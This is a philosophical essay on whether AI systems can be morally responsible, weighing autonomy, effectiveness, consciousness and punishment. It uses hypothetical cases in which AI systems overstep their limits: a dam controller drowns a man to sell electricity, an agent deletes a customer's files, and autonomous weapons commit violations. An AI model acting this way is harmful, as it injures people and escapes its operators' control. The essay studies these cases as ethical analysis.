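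In the constitution, Anthropic also replies to the objection from given goals. It argues that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes that Claude's choices can be its own if they coherently and rationally express what it endorses. This is close to Frankfurt's view. Anyone who thinks Beth isn't autonomous will find this reply inadequate, because Beth endorses her new values too.

### Revising given values

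Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uncomfortable, questions everything he has believed and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we could imagine this story about a robot. If we could, much of their argument would fail, because it applies only to values that an agent can't shed. The son also realises that he has done many bad things and wants to make up for them, which makes sense only if he was responsible for the killings when he committed them. The ability to revise his values must therefore have been enough for responsibility before he used it.

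A machine that judges its values by standards its designers also supplied may still be able to govern itself. The son's discomfort presumably came from a sympathy for other people that he hadn't chosen either. Nobody can question all their values at once, because they need some of them to judge the others. It is more reasonable to require that an agent has enough different values, and learns enough about the effects of its acts, that it could come to reject any particular value it was given.

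This requirement doesn't distinguish Ann from Beth, because Beth would reach the same conclusions as Ann by reflecting on her values. Someone who is sure that only Ann lives by her own values will also want a condition about the past. But that person could still blame Beth for faking the data in a paper, if Beth can see why it is wrong and could be moved by that reason. The case of Lena, who poured away her neighbour's insulin, suggested the same distinction between having values of one's own and being open to blame.

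Current language models can revise their views only to a limited extent. A user's argument usually changes a model's answers only within that conversation, and the developers decide whether to change the model permanently. A model that changes its answer just because a user persists hasn't revised its view. Researchers could test for revision by giving a model good and bad arguments against a value it acquired in training. They would then check whether only the good arguments changed its answers, and whether it acted differently in later tasks.

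Anthropic's constitution deliberately limits how far Claude should act on its own conclusions. Under it, Claude should not undermine human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the present period, although it may disagree openly and decline to take part in things it thinks are wrong. The constitution also sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons, which Claude should keep even when it can't answer an argument against them. These prohibitions resemble the values that Mele's devil installs. But many people would refuse to torture a child whatever anyone said to them, and we don't think they govern themselves any less for it, since they can see what torture does to a child. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon would be like them if it could see what the weapon does to people, and not only that it has to refuse.

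## Effectiveness and efficiency as grounds of responsibility

Effectiveness is how well a system achieves its goal, and efficiency is how much it achieves for the time, energy, data or money it uses. Suppose a hospital tries three diagnostic systems on the same scans, which contain 100 tumours.

| System | Tumours found | Total cost | Cost per tumour found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95 | £20,000 | £211 |
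| B | 95 | £2,000 | £21 |
| C | 60 | £600 | £10 |

A and B are equally effective, but B is ten times as efficient. C is the most efficient but misses forty tumours.

Writers on responsibility often use "effectiveness" and "efficiency" interchangeably. Gounaris and Kosteletos, for example, write "efficiency" in their abstract and "effectiveness" in the corresponding section heading. Their argument concerns effectiveness, since Deep Blue's win over Kasparov did not depend on how little electricity it used.

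Efficiency alone is a poor ground for moral responsibility. Suppose two artificial agents, A and B, miss the same five tumours, but B costs less to run. If A isn't to blame, the lower cost can't make B blameworthy. Defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, as Chollet does, doesn't change this, because intelligence isn't sufficient for responsibility either.

### Bombs and burglars

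Gounaris and Kosteletos object that nobody blames nuclear weapons, although these kill more effectively than the people who make them. They take the comparison from a 2015 open letter in which Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and other researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons and likened them to nuclear arms.

A defender of effectiveness can answer that a bomb doesn't work intelligently, and that machines are responsible only for what they do both effectively and intelligently. Gounaris and Kosteletos reply that this answer relies entirely on intelligence. We already assume that anyone we hold responsible is intelligent, they say, so effectiveness adds nothing.

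An agent may need more than effectiveness to be morally responsible, but this doesn't show that effectiveness is unnecessary. To show that effectiveness makes no difference to responsibility, we have to vary it and keep everything else the same.

| | Very effective | Ineffective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses to act and knows it is wrong | An expert burglar opens a safe in a minute: to blame | A clumsy burglar drills for an hour and gives up: to blame |
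| Chooses nothing and knows nothing | A bomb destroys a city: not to blame | A bomb fails to go off: not to blame |

The verdict stays the same within each row even when performance changes. Gounaris and Kosteletos's conclusion is therefore right, but they need cases like the two burglars to establish it.

Gounaris and Kosteletos make a similar point about talents. People's talents vary enormously, but we try not to give people more or less moral standing because of them. They also mention people with damage to brain areas involved in social emotions, who may plan a murder very well and still receive less blame for it. They exaggerate when they say that such people usually become serial killers. But if even one skilful killer deserves less blame because of brain damage, skill at an act doesn't determine how responsible someone is for it.

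They are less convincing when they accuse philosophers of inconsistency for discussing HAL's moral status but not that of AI weapons, which are also very effective. Robert Sparrow, whom they cite, discussed responsibility for autonomous weapons in 2007.

### Failure, negligence and incompetence

The clumsy burglar also shows that an agent can be to blame without being effective. Someone who shoots at her brother-in-law and misses is another example. Philosophers disagree about whether she is less to blame than if she had hit him, but hardly anyone thinks she isn't to blame at all.

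People seem to blame machines even when no harm results. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that participants blamed an artificial agent less when it caused harm than when, by luck, it caused none. They suspect that this has to do with avoiding responsibility gaps. Perhaps people look harder for a human to blame once there is a victim.

Negligence is a clearer case, because we can blame someone for performing poorly. A pharmacist who chats to a colleague while filling a bottle may put in the wrong pills. She didn't mean to harm anyone, but she could and should have been more careful. If responsibility required great effectiveness, she could defend herself by proving that she was incompetent. The legal definition that Dennett quotes lists negligence as a culpable state, although it calls it "nonmental".

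Incompetence sometimes excuses people. If a pilot collapses and a passenger tries to land the plane and crashes, we don't blame the passenger for flying badly. But we would blame a pilot who got the job by lying about having a licence, because he chose to put himself in a position where his incompetence could kill people.

Responsibility still requires some power to act, since it requires control. But an agent can have control without performing well. The woman with the gun controlled whether she pulled the trigger, even though she couldn't make the bullet go where she wanted.

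### Descartes, Montaigne and Dennett

Philosophers have long disagreed about what superior performance shows. According to Gounaris and Kosteletos, Descartes treated it as evidence that animals and machines are inferior to humans, Montaigne as evidence that animals are superior, and Dennett as evidence that machines are our equals. Gounaris and Kosteletos conclude that philosophers have no consistent way of using superior performance as evidence.

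Descartes accepted that animals do many things better than we do. In a letter of 1646 to the Marquess of Newcastle, he compared them to a clock, which tells the time better than our own judgment can. But he had already argued in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that such skill isn't evidence of reason. He thought of reason as a tool that works in every kind of situation, so if animals outdid us by reasoning better, they would outdo us at everything. Because they excel at some things and fail at others, he concluded that their successes come from the way their bodies are built. A machine would likewise need a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action, and he thought it could never have enough of them to cope with everything that happens in life.

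Descartes's evidence therefore includes both a machine's superior performance at some tasks and its failure at others. Deep Blue fits his description, since it could only play chess. The general-purpose models of 2026 fit it much less well. One language model can translate a contract, find a fault in a program and work on a mathematical proof, without engineers building a separate part for each task. This removes Descartes's main reason for thinking that a machine could never be versatile.

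Descartes's observation that machines perform unevenly is still partly true. Irrelevant details, for example, misled several of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested on moral cases. Many human skills, such as getting a struggling toddler dressed, also involve much more than producing text. But unevenness is weak evidence that something lacks reason, because people are uneven too. A brilliant mathematician can be a terrible judge of character. If machines eventually excelled at everything, Descartes's argument that they can't reason would fail, but showing that they are responsible would take a further argument.

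In his "Apology for Raymond Sebond", written several decades before Descartes's *Discourse*, Montaigne asked why a spider would make her web thicker in one place and looser in another if she couldn't deliberate. He argued that we should infer similar abilities from similar results, which resembles Danaher's argument that we should judge robots by their behaviour. Spiders are a poor example, though, because they can build good webs without having learned how. And on Gounaris and Kosteletos's account, Montaigne concluded that humans should respect animals. That would make a spider a moral patient, but he wasn't arguing that we should blame it for what it does.

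Dennett used Deep Blue's performance to decide who deserved the credit for a chess game. Descartes asked what produces an animal's behaviour, and Montaigne asked how animals compare with us. They were answering different questions, so their different conclusions about superior performance needn't be inconsistent. None of these arguments implies that superior performance is enough to make an agent open to blame.

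### Credit, achievement and moral praise

We can give someone credit for a result without praising them morally. Suppose a surgeon performs a brilliant operation on a film star for the publicity, while a doctor of average ability walks six miles through snow to sit with a dying patient. The surgeon deserves credit for the operation, but the other doctor deserves more moral praise.

A machine might deserve the same kind of credit as the surgeon. Suppose a language model produces a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, and a proof-checking program confirms every step. Mathematicians must still make sure that the program checked the right statement, but once they have, it is hard to deny that the model found the proof, just as Deep Blue found its moves. If nobody has checked the proof, there may be nothing to take credit for yet. If the model's developer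 announces it as certain and it turns out to be wrong, we can blame the developer for carelessness. Neither a correct proof nor a mistaken one shows that the model had good or ill will towards anybody.

Even credit may require more than producing a good result. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm assess an achievement by how valuable the result is, how far the person brought it about other than by luck, how much effort, time or other sacrifice it took, and whether she acted voluntarily. The model that found the proof does well on value and contribution. It is much less clear that the model sacrificed anything or acted voluntarily. On this account, greater efficiency can make something less of an achievement because it reduces the sacrifice involved, although finding an easier method can also be an achievement.

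The person who typed the problem into the model has little claim to the proof either, since she contributed little to it. The proof may be valuable without being fully anyone's achievement. Danaher and Nyholm call human workers' loss of opportunities for achievement an "achievement gap".

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can deserve blame for a bad result merely because they were reckless or negligent, whereas credit for a good one requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who publishes a chatbot's essay under her own name deserves little credit if it is excellent. But if it falsely accuses a neighbour of theft and she didn't bother to check, having done little work doesn't excuse her.

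Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public agrees by surveying 1,802 people in four countries. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. The post either helps many people or spreads harmful disinformation. Robin wrote it without AI, with a standard language model, or with a "personalized" model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points the ratings rose or fell when Robin used AI. It omits Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the comparison with unaided writing.

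| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalized model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalized model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using a standard model significantly reduced Robin's credit in all three countries. Neither model significantly reduced Robin's blame in any of them, and the only other statistically significant changes were the two increases in blame in the United Kingdom. Robin may have kept more credit with the personalized model because it drew on Robin's past work, though in China the difference between the two models wasn't significant. Earp and colleagues caution that credit and blame were on separate scales, so comparing them directly may be misleading.

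The experiment also doesn't show whether the credit Robin lost went to the machine, because participants rated only Robin. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) says that the public tends to credit the system with some of the good parts. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that some philosophers regard the outputs as works with no author. If they are right, the user's lost credit may go to no one.

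In academic publishing, producing good work is already not enough to qualify as an author. Porsdam Mann and colleagues apply the four criteria for authorship recommended by an international committee of medical journal editors. They think a language model can arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the research and drafting the paper, but can't approve the final version in the intended sense or be accountable for the paper's accuracy. *What Makes Creation Human?* likewise requires an author to be able to defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it.

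### Greater ability and greater duties

Ability affects responsibility most clearly through the principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If a child is drowning, a strong swimmer may have a duty to swim out to the child. Someone who can't swim has no such duty, though he ought to call for help. Because the swimmer is able to do more, she is responsible for more if she does nothing.

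Nicole Vincent and Filippo Santoni de Sio have explored this idea in work on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve thinking. Vincent considers the view that responsibility depends on mental capacity. We hold people less responsible when they lose certain capacities and more responsible when they recover them, so people who raise those capacities above normal might become responsible for more. With a colleague, Vincent and Santoni de Sio have also argued that if a safe drug reliably improved surgeons' performance, surgeons might sometimes have a duty to take it.

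A similar argument for machines would need another premise. The principle that "ought" implies "can" means that an agent has no duty to do what it can't do, but it doesn't follow that an agent has a duty to do whatever it can. A Newfoundland dog may swim better than the lifeguard, but it has no duty to rescue anyone, and training it to swim faster wouldn't give it one. The surgeon can acquire new duties because she is already a moral agent.

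It also matters which ability improves. Vincent is concerned with the mental capacities on which responsibility depends, such as self-control. If the hospital's scheduling program became able to understand that a delay could kill a patient, and to treat this as a reason against the delay, that would be relevant to whether we could blame it, whereas producing the same timetable in half the time would not.

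More capable machines enlarge the duties of the people who use them. With £20,000, a hospital could read one batch of scans with system A or ten with system B. An administrator who had only A could truthfully say she couldn't afford to check the other nine batches, but she loses that excuse once B is available. B's efficiency therefore affects what the administrator is to blame for, even if B itself is never to blame.

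### Arkin's lawful robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Bellaby (2021) explains in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that Arkin suggests adapting those laws and the military's rules of engagement so that machines can use them to make decisions. Gounaris and Kosteletos report the usual arguments for such weapons, that they wouldn't make mistakes from exhaustion or commit atrocities in revenge. Noel Sharkey objects that sensors may be able to detect a human but can't reliably tell a civilian from a combatant.

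Suppose engineers solve that problem, and robots then break the law in 5 of 1,000 engagements, compared with 20 for human soldiers. This would be a serious argument for using the robots, but it wouldn't show that they are responsible for the 5 violations or deserve moral praise for the other 995 engagements. Nobody morally praises a speed limiter, even though it keeps a lorry within the limit more reliably than most drivers could.

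A robot's lack of temptation doesn't by itself make it undeserving of praise. We admire a soldier who has just seen his friends killed and still spares a prisoner, but a soldier so decent that revenge never crosses his mind can deserve praise too. Both soldiers understand why the prisoner's life matters, unlike a speed limiter, which has no understanding of the people it protects. A robot might have such understanding, but a low number of violations wouldn't prove it, since strict rules could produce the same record.

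Bellaby argues that even if a weapon caused only justified harm, someone would still have to take responsibility for that harm. His claim makes more sense if responsibility means what Duff calls answerability, which requires someone to be prepared to explain why the killing was justified. He can't mean that someone would be to blame, because a justified killing isn't wrong. Bellaby also says that no system could guarantee that all its decisions would be justified. That is a good reason for caution, but Arkin's comparison requires only that robots do better than soldiers.

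Bellaby then presents a dilemma. A weapon that can't question its programming isn't a full moral agent, so it can't take responsibility for what it does. One that could question and rewrite its most basic principles might be responsible but would be too unpredictable to use. If he is right, the strict rule-following that would make Arkin's robots dependable would also keep them from being responsible.

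The second half of the dilemma is doubtful, because some people are both dependable and responsible. A soldier who can question any order may still refuse every time to shoot a prisoner, because he understands why it is wrong. His commander can predict this, and we could still blame the soldier if he ever shot one.

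## Consciousness, liability to blame, and the three conditions together

Suppose an AI system runs the dams on a river. It forecasts rain, sells electricity and schedules repairs, and no human approves its decisions. It wastes less water than any team of engineers has. One evening the price of electricity jumps, and the system opens a sluice to generate more. The surge drowns a man fishing downstream. The system had a camera image of him and an accurate forecast of how high the water would rise.

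This dam controller is intelligent, technically autonomous and highly effective. It may even have known that the man would drown, if having an accurate forecast counts as knowing. But suppose his death had no bearing on the decision, because the controller weighs only water, electricity and money, and nothing anyone could tell it about drowning would change that. Then it can't respond to moral reasons, and better forecasts or another year without supervision wouldn't give it that ability.

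We would blame a human engineer who thought only of money because we assume she could have seen the man's life as a reason to wait. We can't assume this of the controller, so the comparison doesn't justify blaming it.

Suppose a company builds a better controller that treats a risk to life as a reason to keep the sluice shut, can explain why, and applies the explanation sensibly in new situations. It then opens the sluice for the money despite such a risk. Many philosophers would say that even this controller isn't to blame unless it is phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that controller.

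### Himma on what moral agency presupposes

Himma argues in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* that a moral agent needs two capacities, and that both presuppose consciousness. The first is the capacity to choose its acts freely, which requires at least that it directly causes them. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry doesn't freely choose to lash out. The second is the capacity to know right from wrong. This requires concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and a grasp of basic principles, such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. The agent must also recognize which facts make a principle relevant and apply it correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to someone.

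Himma acknowledges that none of these requirements mentions consciousness, but he thinks free choice presupposes it because choosing freely involves conscious deliberation. Yet the better controller compares its options and directly causes the sluice to open. If Himma replies that it doesn't really deliberate, since nothing in it is conscious, he assumes what he needs to show.

Himma also argues that it is irrational to praise or censure something that can't feel anything like pride or shame. Yet people blame the dead, as when a historian condemns a medieval king for a massacre without expecting him to feel ashamed. This shows that blame can be fitting when it has no chance of causing a feeling, though it doesn't show that an unconscious agent can be blamed, because the king was conscious when he ordered the massacre. Himma therefore needs another reason to think that an agent must be able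 to feel at the time it acts.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It would give to charity, break promises and apologise exactly as people do, but without feeling sympathy or guilt. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. She concludes that it could not, and that algorithms can't be moral agents either, because they also lack experiences.

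Véliz's main argument is that an agent has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. It need not have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt other pains. When people consider doing something, they imagine how it would feel to those affected, and this moves them. A being that has never felt anything can't do this, so nothing matters to it. Its "values" would only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

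Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. The zombie moves, as a person would. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has no idea what pain is.

She also says that a killer robot can't become a pacifist after reflecting on its victims, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. But a moral zombie behaves just as we do, so some zombies would leave the army on grounds of conscience. These examples therefore don't support the claim that feeling is necessary. They also fit present systems less well than those of 2021, because people now give language models reasons in ordinary words, and these often change what a model does, though bad reasons can change it too.

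Véliz does try to connect feeling with behaviour. She doubts that anyone could reduce morality to a set of instructions, and thinks that an unfeeling machine would have to follow rough substitutes for moral reasons. A machine programmed to avoid making people cry, for example, would need an exception for vaccinating children, and further exceptions for cases that nobody had foreseen. This is a good objection to hand-written rules, but language models don't work from such rules and would be unlikely to mistake a vaccination for an assault. They make other mistakes, such as missing a morally relevant fact among irrelevant ones. Feeling might help a machine avoid these mistakes, but Véliz gives no reason to think that only feeling could.

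Her practical worry is that people who blame algorithms will excuse the algorithms' makers. This may be a reason to be careful about whom we blame in public, but it isn't evidence about what a machine understands.

### Semler's four capacities

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines philosophers joining a team of engineers who can give a robot any capacity except consciousness, and argues that they could make it a moral agent. By "consciousness" she means phenomenal consciousness. She accepts that a moral agent needs what Ned Block calls access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, memory and other mental work. The controller's forecast could be available in this way even if there is nothing it is like to be the controller.

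Semler identifies four capacities that moral agency requires: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that each can exist without consciousness.

The standard theory defines action as behaviour caused in the right way by beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler says that none of these states has to feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea's desire for a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't come with any feeling either. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire.

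According to Semler, toddlers can act without being moral agents because they lack moral concepts. She thinks a person could have the concept of sandpaper, and know that it is rough, without ever having touched any. Pain is a harder case, because part of the concept is what pain feels like. But we use a third-person concept of pain when we think about somebody else's. An unfeeling agent with this concept would know that people want pain to stop, that it affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations.

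The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares the concept of wrongness to that of red, and imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the colour of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions sighted people do, but she couldn't grasp why some colours make people feel calm or happy. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept of red. She can learn how colours affect people, and might even work out that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood.

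Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and deciding accordingly. For example, Aleks can walk home by a short path, where he would injure a bystander, or a longer one, where nobody would get hurt. He has to notice the danger, count it against the short path, and be able to choose the long one because of it. Véliz says that an agent must also "feel the pull" of a reason. Semler agrees that people often feel it. But if we discovered that a woman had made a long series of careful moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also lead people to choose wrongly, especially when their own interests are at stake.

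For moral understanding, Semler uses Hills's list of abilities, which does not include feeling. She replies to those who think that understanding requires empathy by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. An agent with only cognitive empathy could still take every fact about a victim's feelings into account.

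Semler also doubts that we understand other people's suffering by extending our own. Someone with depression, for example, could fairly object if Mel claimed to understand depression from having been sad. We also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine being an octopus.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because everyone in them is conscious. Kaitlyn holds one belief without feeling anything, but she has felt plenty of other things. Véliz claims that an agent needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain to build on, and cases in which people lack one particular experience don't refute that.

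Semler acknowledges that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that one could is partly speculative. But she puts the burden of proof on her opponents, who have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt pain would help an agent understand morality more broadly. It isn't obvious, for example, how having felt pain helps anyone see why rigging an election is wrong.

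This is a fair demand. Suppose a human engineer and the better controller both open a sluice for the money. Each can explain why it was wrong, and each would have kept the sluice shut if a family had been on the bank. Véliz has to say that the engineer understands something the controller doesn't, even if the difference never shows in what they can do. She may be right, just as sighted people know something about red that blind people don't. But it is hard to see why this difference should excuse the controller, which knew that the man would die and that this was a reason to wait.

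Véliz could answer that the controller's real deficiency is that it doesn't care about anything. Following Hume, she thinks beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act morally. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent can have desires, including a desire that other people do well. It might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying desires about itself. But Semler defines a desire by what it does, whereas Véliz thinks a state nobody feels isn't a desire.

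Véliz and Semler would disagree in the same way over Strawson's idea that blame responds to a lack of regard. If regard means giving people's interests their proper weight, the better controller is capable of it and failed to show it. If regard has to be felt, the controller is exempt from blame. Semler concedes that people who base their theory of responsibility on emotions won't accept her conclusion. Behdadi and Munthe complain that the debate is stuck between "standard" and "functionalist" conceptions of moral agency, and on this point it does seem to be, since Véliz and Semler could agree about everything the controller does and still disagree about whether to blame it.

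### Knowing that the act is one's own

In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) begin with the control and knowledge conditions rather than consciousness. They conclude that these conditions, as philosophers usually understand them, don't exclude AI systems in principle.

They understand control as reasons-responsiveness, which doesn't always involve conscious thought. Someone who jumps into a river to save a child without thinking about it has still responded to a reason. A machine can detect that a person needs help without having a sensor for needing help. People have no such sensor either, and rely on signs such as shouting and waving arms, which a machine can also detect.

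On the knowledge condition, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out that machines already predict the consequences of different options, sometimes better than people can. They argue that the awareness this condition requires is having information readily available to guide behaviour. A driver who is thinking about something else is aware in this sense of the pedestrians around him, which helps explain why we can blame him for hitting one. They also cite a 2007 survey in which people attributed a great deal of agency to God but hardly any experience. This suggests the public doesn't think agency requires feeling, though the public could be wrong.

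They treat awareness of right and wrong too quickly. They say it requires only a function that takes an act and its circumstances and returns a verdict, such as "permissible" or "wrong". A machine with such a function might be no better off than Nora, who gets all her verdicts from her aunt. They consider the objection that machines don't understand why wrong acts are wrong, and reply that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could hold an intelligible conversation, so an AI system might be able to hold a moral one. But Searle's Chinese Room also gives intelligible answers, and the dispute is about whether it understands them. To meet the objection, they would need something like Semler's argument that understanding is a set of abilities.

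They find awareness of one's own act the most troublesome condition for machines. They imagine a test for COVID-19 that changes the colour of an infected person's nose. Marta, who believes that infected people should stay at home, takes the test, but a trick of the light hides the change from her and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she doesn't realise that she is the Marta he means, she knows that Marta is doing wrong but still isn't to blame. To be responsible, she has to be able to think that *she herself* is going out with the disease.

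Philosophers call this kind of awareness first-personal, or *de se*. An agent doesn't automatically gain it by learning more facts about the world. Adapting an example from David Lewis, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine two robots, C3PO and R2D2, that know every impersonal fact about their surroundings, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. Neither can deduce from these facts which robot it is. Giving each robot a name or label doesn't solve the problem, because the robot would still have to know that the label was its own.

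A similar problem could arise with language-model agents. Suppose a company runs fifty copies of one agent, and a shared log records that agent 31 has deleted a customer's files. Agent 31 could read the log and judge the deletion wrong without connecting it with itself. If its instructions say that it is agent 31, it may write "I deleted the files" and restore them while the other forty-nine carry on working. It might then be aware of the act as its own, or it might only be using the label "agent 31" correctly.

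Philosophers have no agreed theory of first-person awareness that would settle this. Some explain it by conscious experience, and if they are right, responsibility requires consciousness after all, though for a different reason from the one Véliz gives. Sebastián has proposed elsewhere that its basic form depends on states that help a system maintain itself, as living things do. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't do that. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say that if Cappelen and Dever are right, the common reluctance to treat machines as moral agents is probably unjustified.

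### Sparrow's argument from punishment

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. In his example, the weapon has reasons for what it does, but they are reasons for which a human would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow thinks that nobody could properly hold the machine itself responsible, because nobody could punish it. His argument against blaming the machine runs roughly as follows:

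1. An agent is morally responsible for a wrong only if it is possible to punish that agent.
2. To punish an agent is to make it suffer.
3. A machine can't suffer.
4. So a machine can't be morally responsible for a wrong.

A wider worry is that there would be nobody to punish. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest version. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, take Sparrow's point to be that such robots would be too unlike us for blame or praise to mean anything. Véliz agrees with Sparrow about punishment. She says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only someone who values it.

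We can test the first premise on a human. Oskar, an elderly man who has outlived his family, poisons a former business partner over an old quarrel. He tells the police, truthfully, that he doesn't mind where he spends the rest of his life. In prison he will have food and time to read. He has no money to lose and isn't afraid of dying. The court may have no way to make him suffer, but nobody would conclude that he is blameless.

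Sparrow could reply that Oskar can still suffer, for example by coming to feel remorse, whereas an unfeeling machine never could. So suppose that, before the murder, a brain injury had left Oskar unable to feel pain, grief, fear or boredom, although he still had aims, reasoned well and could explain why poisoning people is wrong. (Real brain injuries are rarely so selective.) Anyone who would still blame him must reject the first premise. Those who would excuse him will probably say that he no longer cares about anything, or can't really grasp what he did. But then Sparrow's argument rests on the same grounds as Véliz's, because Oskar's indifference or lack of understanding excuses him and the impossibility of punishing him adds nothing.

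In ordinary life too, a person can be to blame even when punishment is inappropriate or impossible. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend may deserve blame, though it would be absurd to punish her. A bomber who dies in his own explosion is to blame for the other deaths. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller make the more general point that an agent can be responsible for an act even if she ceases to exist immediately afterwards. Semler suggests that anyone mainly concerned with retribution should make clear that they aren't talking about moral agency itself.

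The second premise is also open to question. A court that bans a reckless driver from the roads punishes her even if she finds she prefers the train. The river authority could frustrate the controller's aims by taking the dams away from it. Véliz would presumably call this maintenance rather than punishment, on the grounds that nothing matters to the controller. But then the argument again depends on whether a being without feelings can care about anything.

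Sparrow allows that a machine might one day be able to suffer, but it would then be a moral patient, and sending it to fight in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone. Zárdai presents a similar dilemma in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (2023). A machine without human-like capacities isn't a proper subject of blame or punishment, so it shouldn't decide whom to kill. Zárdai assumes that a machine with all of these capacities would be conscious, and argues that creating it for war would be cruel. Semler would reject the assumption, since her robot has the capacities without being conscious. In any case, Zárdai's objection to machines with these capacities is that they shouldn't be built for war, and he grants that they could be responsible.

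### Eight cases compared

The table compares eight agents. The missile follows a target its operator chose, and the child is three years old. "Disputed" means people who know the facts of the case still disagree.

| Case | Intelligence | Technical autonomy | Self-government | Effectiveness | Moral responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided missile | very little | yes, once fired | no | high | no |
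| Deep Blue | disputed: high, but only at chess | yes, in choosing moves | no | high | no |
| Current language-model agent | high | yes, within a task | disputed | high at many tasks | disputed, usually denied |
| HAL | high | yes | disputed | high, until Bowman disconnects it | disputed |
| Psychopath | average | yes | disputed | varies | disputed |
| Child | limited | yes, for short periods | very little | low | no |
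| Corporation | high | disputed | disputed | varies | disputed |
| Ordinary adult | average | yes | yes | varies | yes |

Whether Deep Blue is intelligent depends on whether intelligence has to be broad. A corporation acts only through its members, so it is unclear whether it operates without human control. Semler leaves open whether corporations are moral agents, but says that if they aren't, it won't be because they lack consciousness.

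People disagree about how psychopaths' emotional deficits affect their moral understanding. Véliz doesn't regard them as full moral agents. She cites evidence that the psychopaths who tolerate pain best also tend to be the most callous, and suggests that moral agency may require a certain sensitivity to pain. Semler thinks psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that poor self-control may explain their behaviour better than a lack of empathy does.

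The disputes about language-model agents could change as the systems do. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, or agents in a strong sense, by about 2035. Someone who thinks language-model agents aren't responsible because they aren't conscious may then have to reconsider.

Even the last row has its critics, since Pereboom would excuse ordinary adults too.

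### Whether the three conditions are sufficient together

Deep Blue is the simplest counterexample to the claim that intelligence, technical autonomy and effectiveness together make an agent responsible, since even Dennett thinks it falls short of full moral responsibility. A defender could object that Deep Blue never had the chance to do anything wrong, but the hospital's scheduling program did. That program is intelligent in Gounaris and Kosteletos's sense, runs by itself and outperforms human planners, but it does not understand that patients can die.

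If intelligence has to be broad, neither program is intelligent enough. The clearest remaining candidates are HAL and current language-model agents, and both are marked "disputed" in the last column. Citing a language-model agent as a counterexample would only persuade people who already think it isn't responsible.

The original dam controller is meant to fill this gap, because it has broad abilities but can't treat anyone's death as a reason. A defender of the three conditions could deny that such a system is possible, because perhaps anything intelligent enough to run a river, trade electricity and predict what people will do would also come to see why drowning them is wrong. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes this doubtful but doesn't rule it out, since an agent with a terrible goal might still understand morality. But this defence concedes that broad intelligence makes an agent responsible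 only because it brings moral understanding. Moral understanding would then be the real condition, and the agent's high performance would be a sign that it meets it.

The claim is more plausible if "autonomy" means self-government. The ordinary adult, who is responsible, is the only agent in the table with an undisputed "yes" for self-government. But one case is weak support. If self-government means acting on desires that one endorses, Wolf's JoJo is a possible counterexample, since he could also be clever and very successful.

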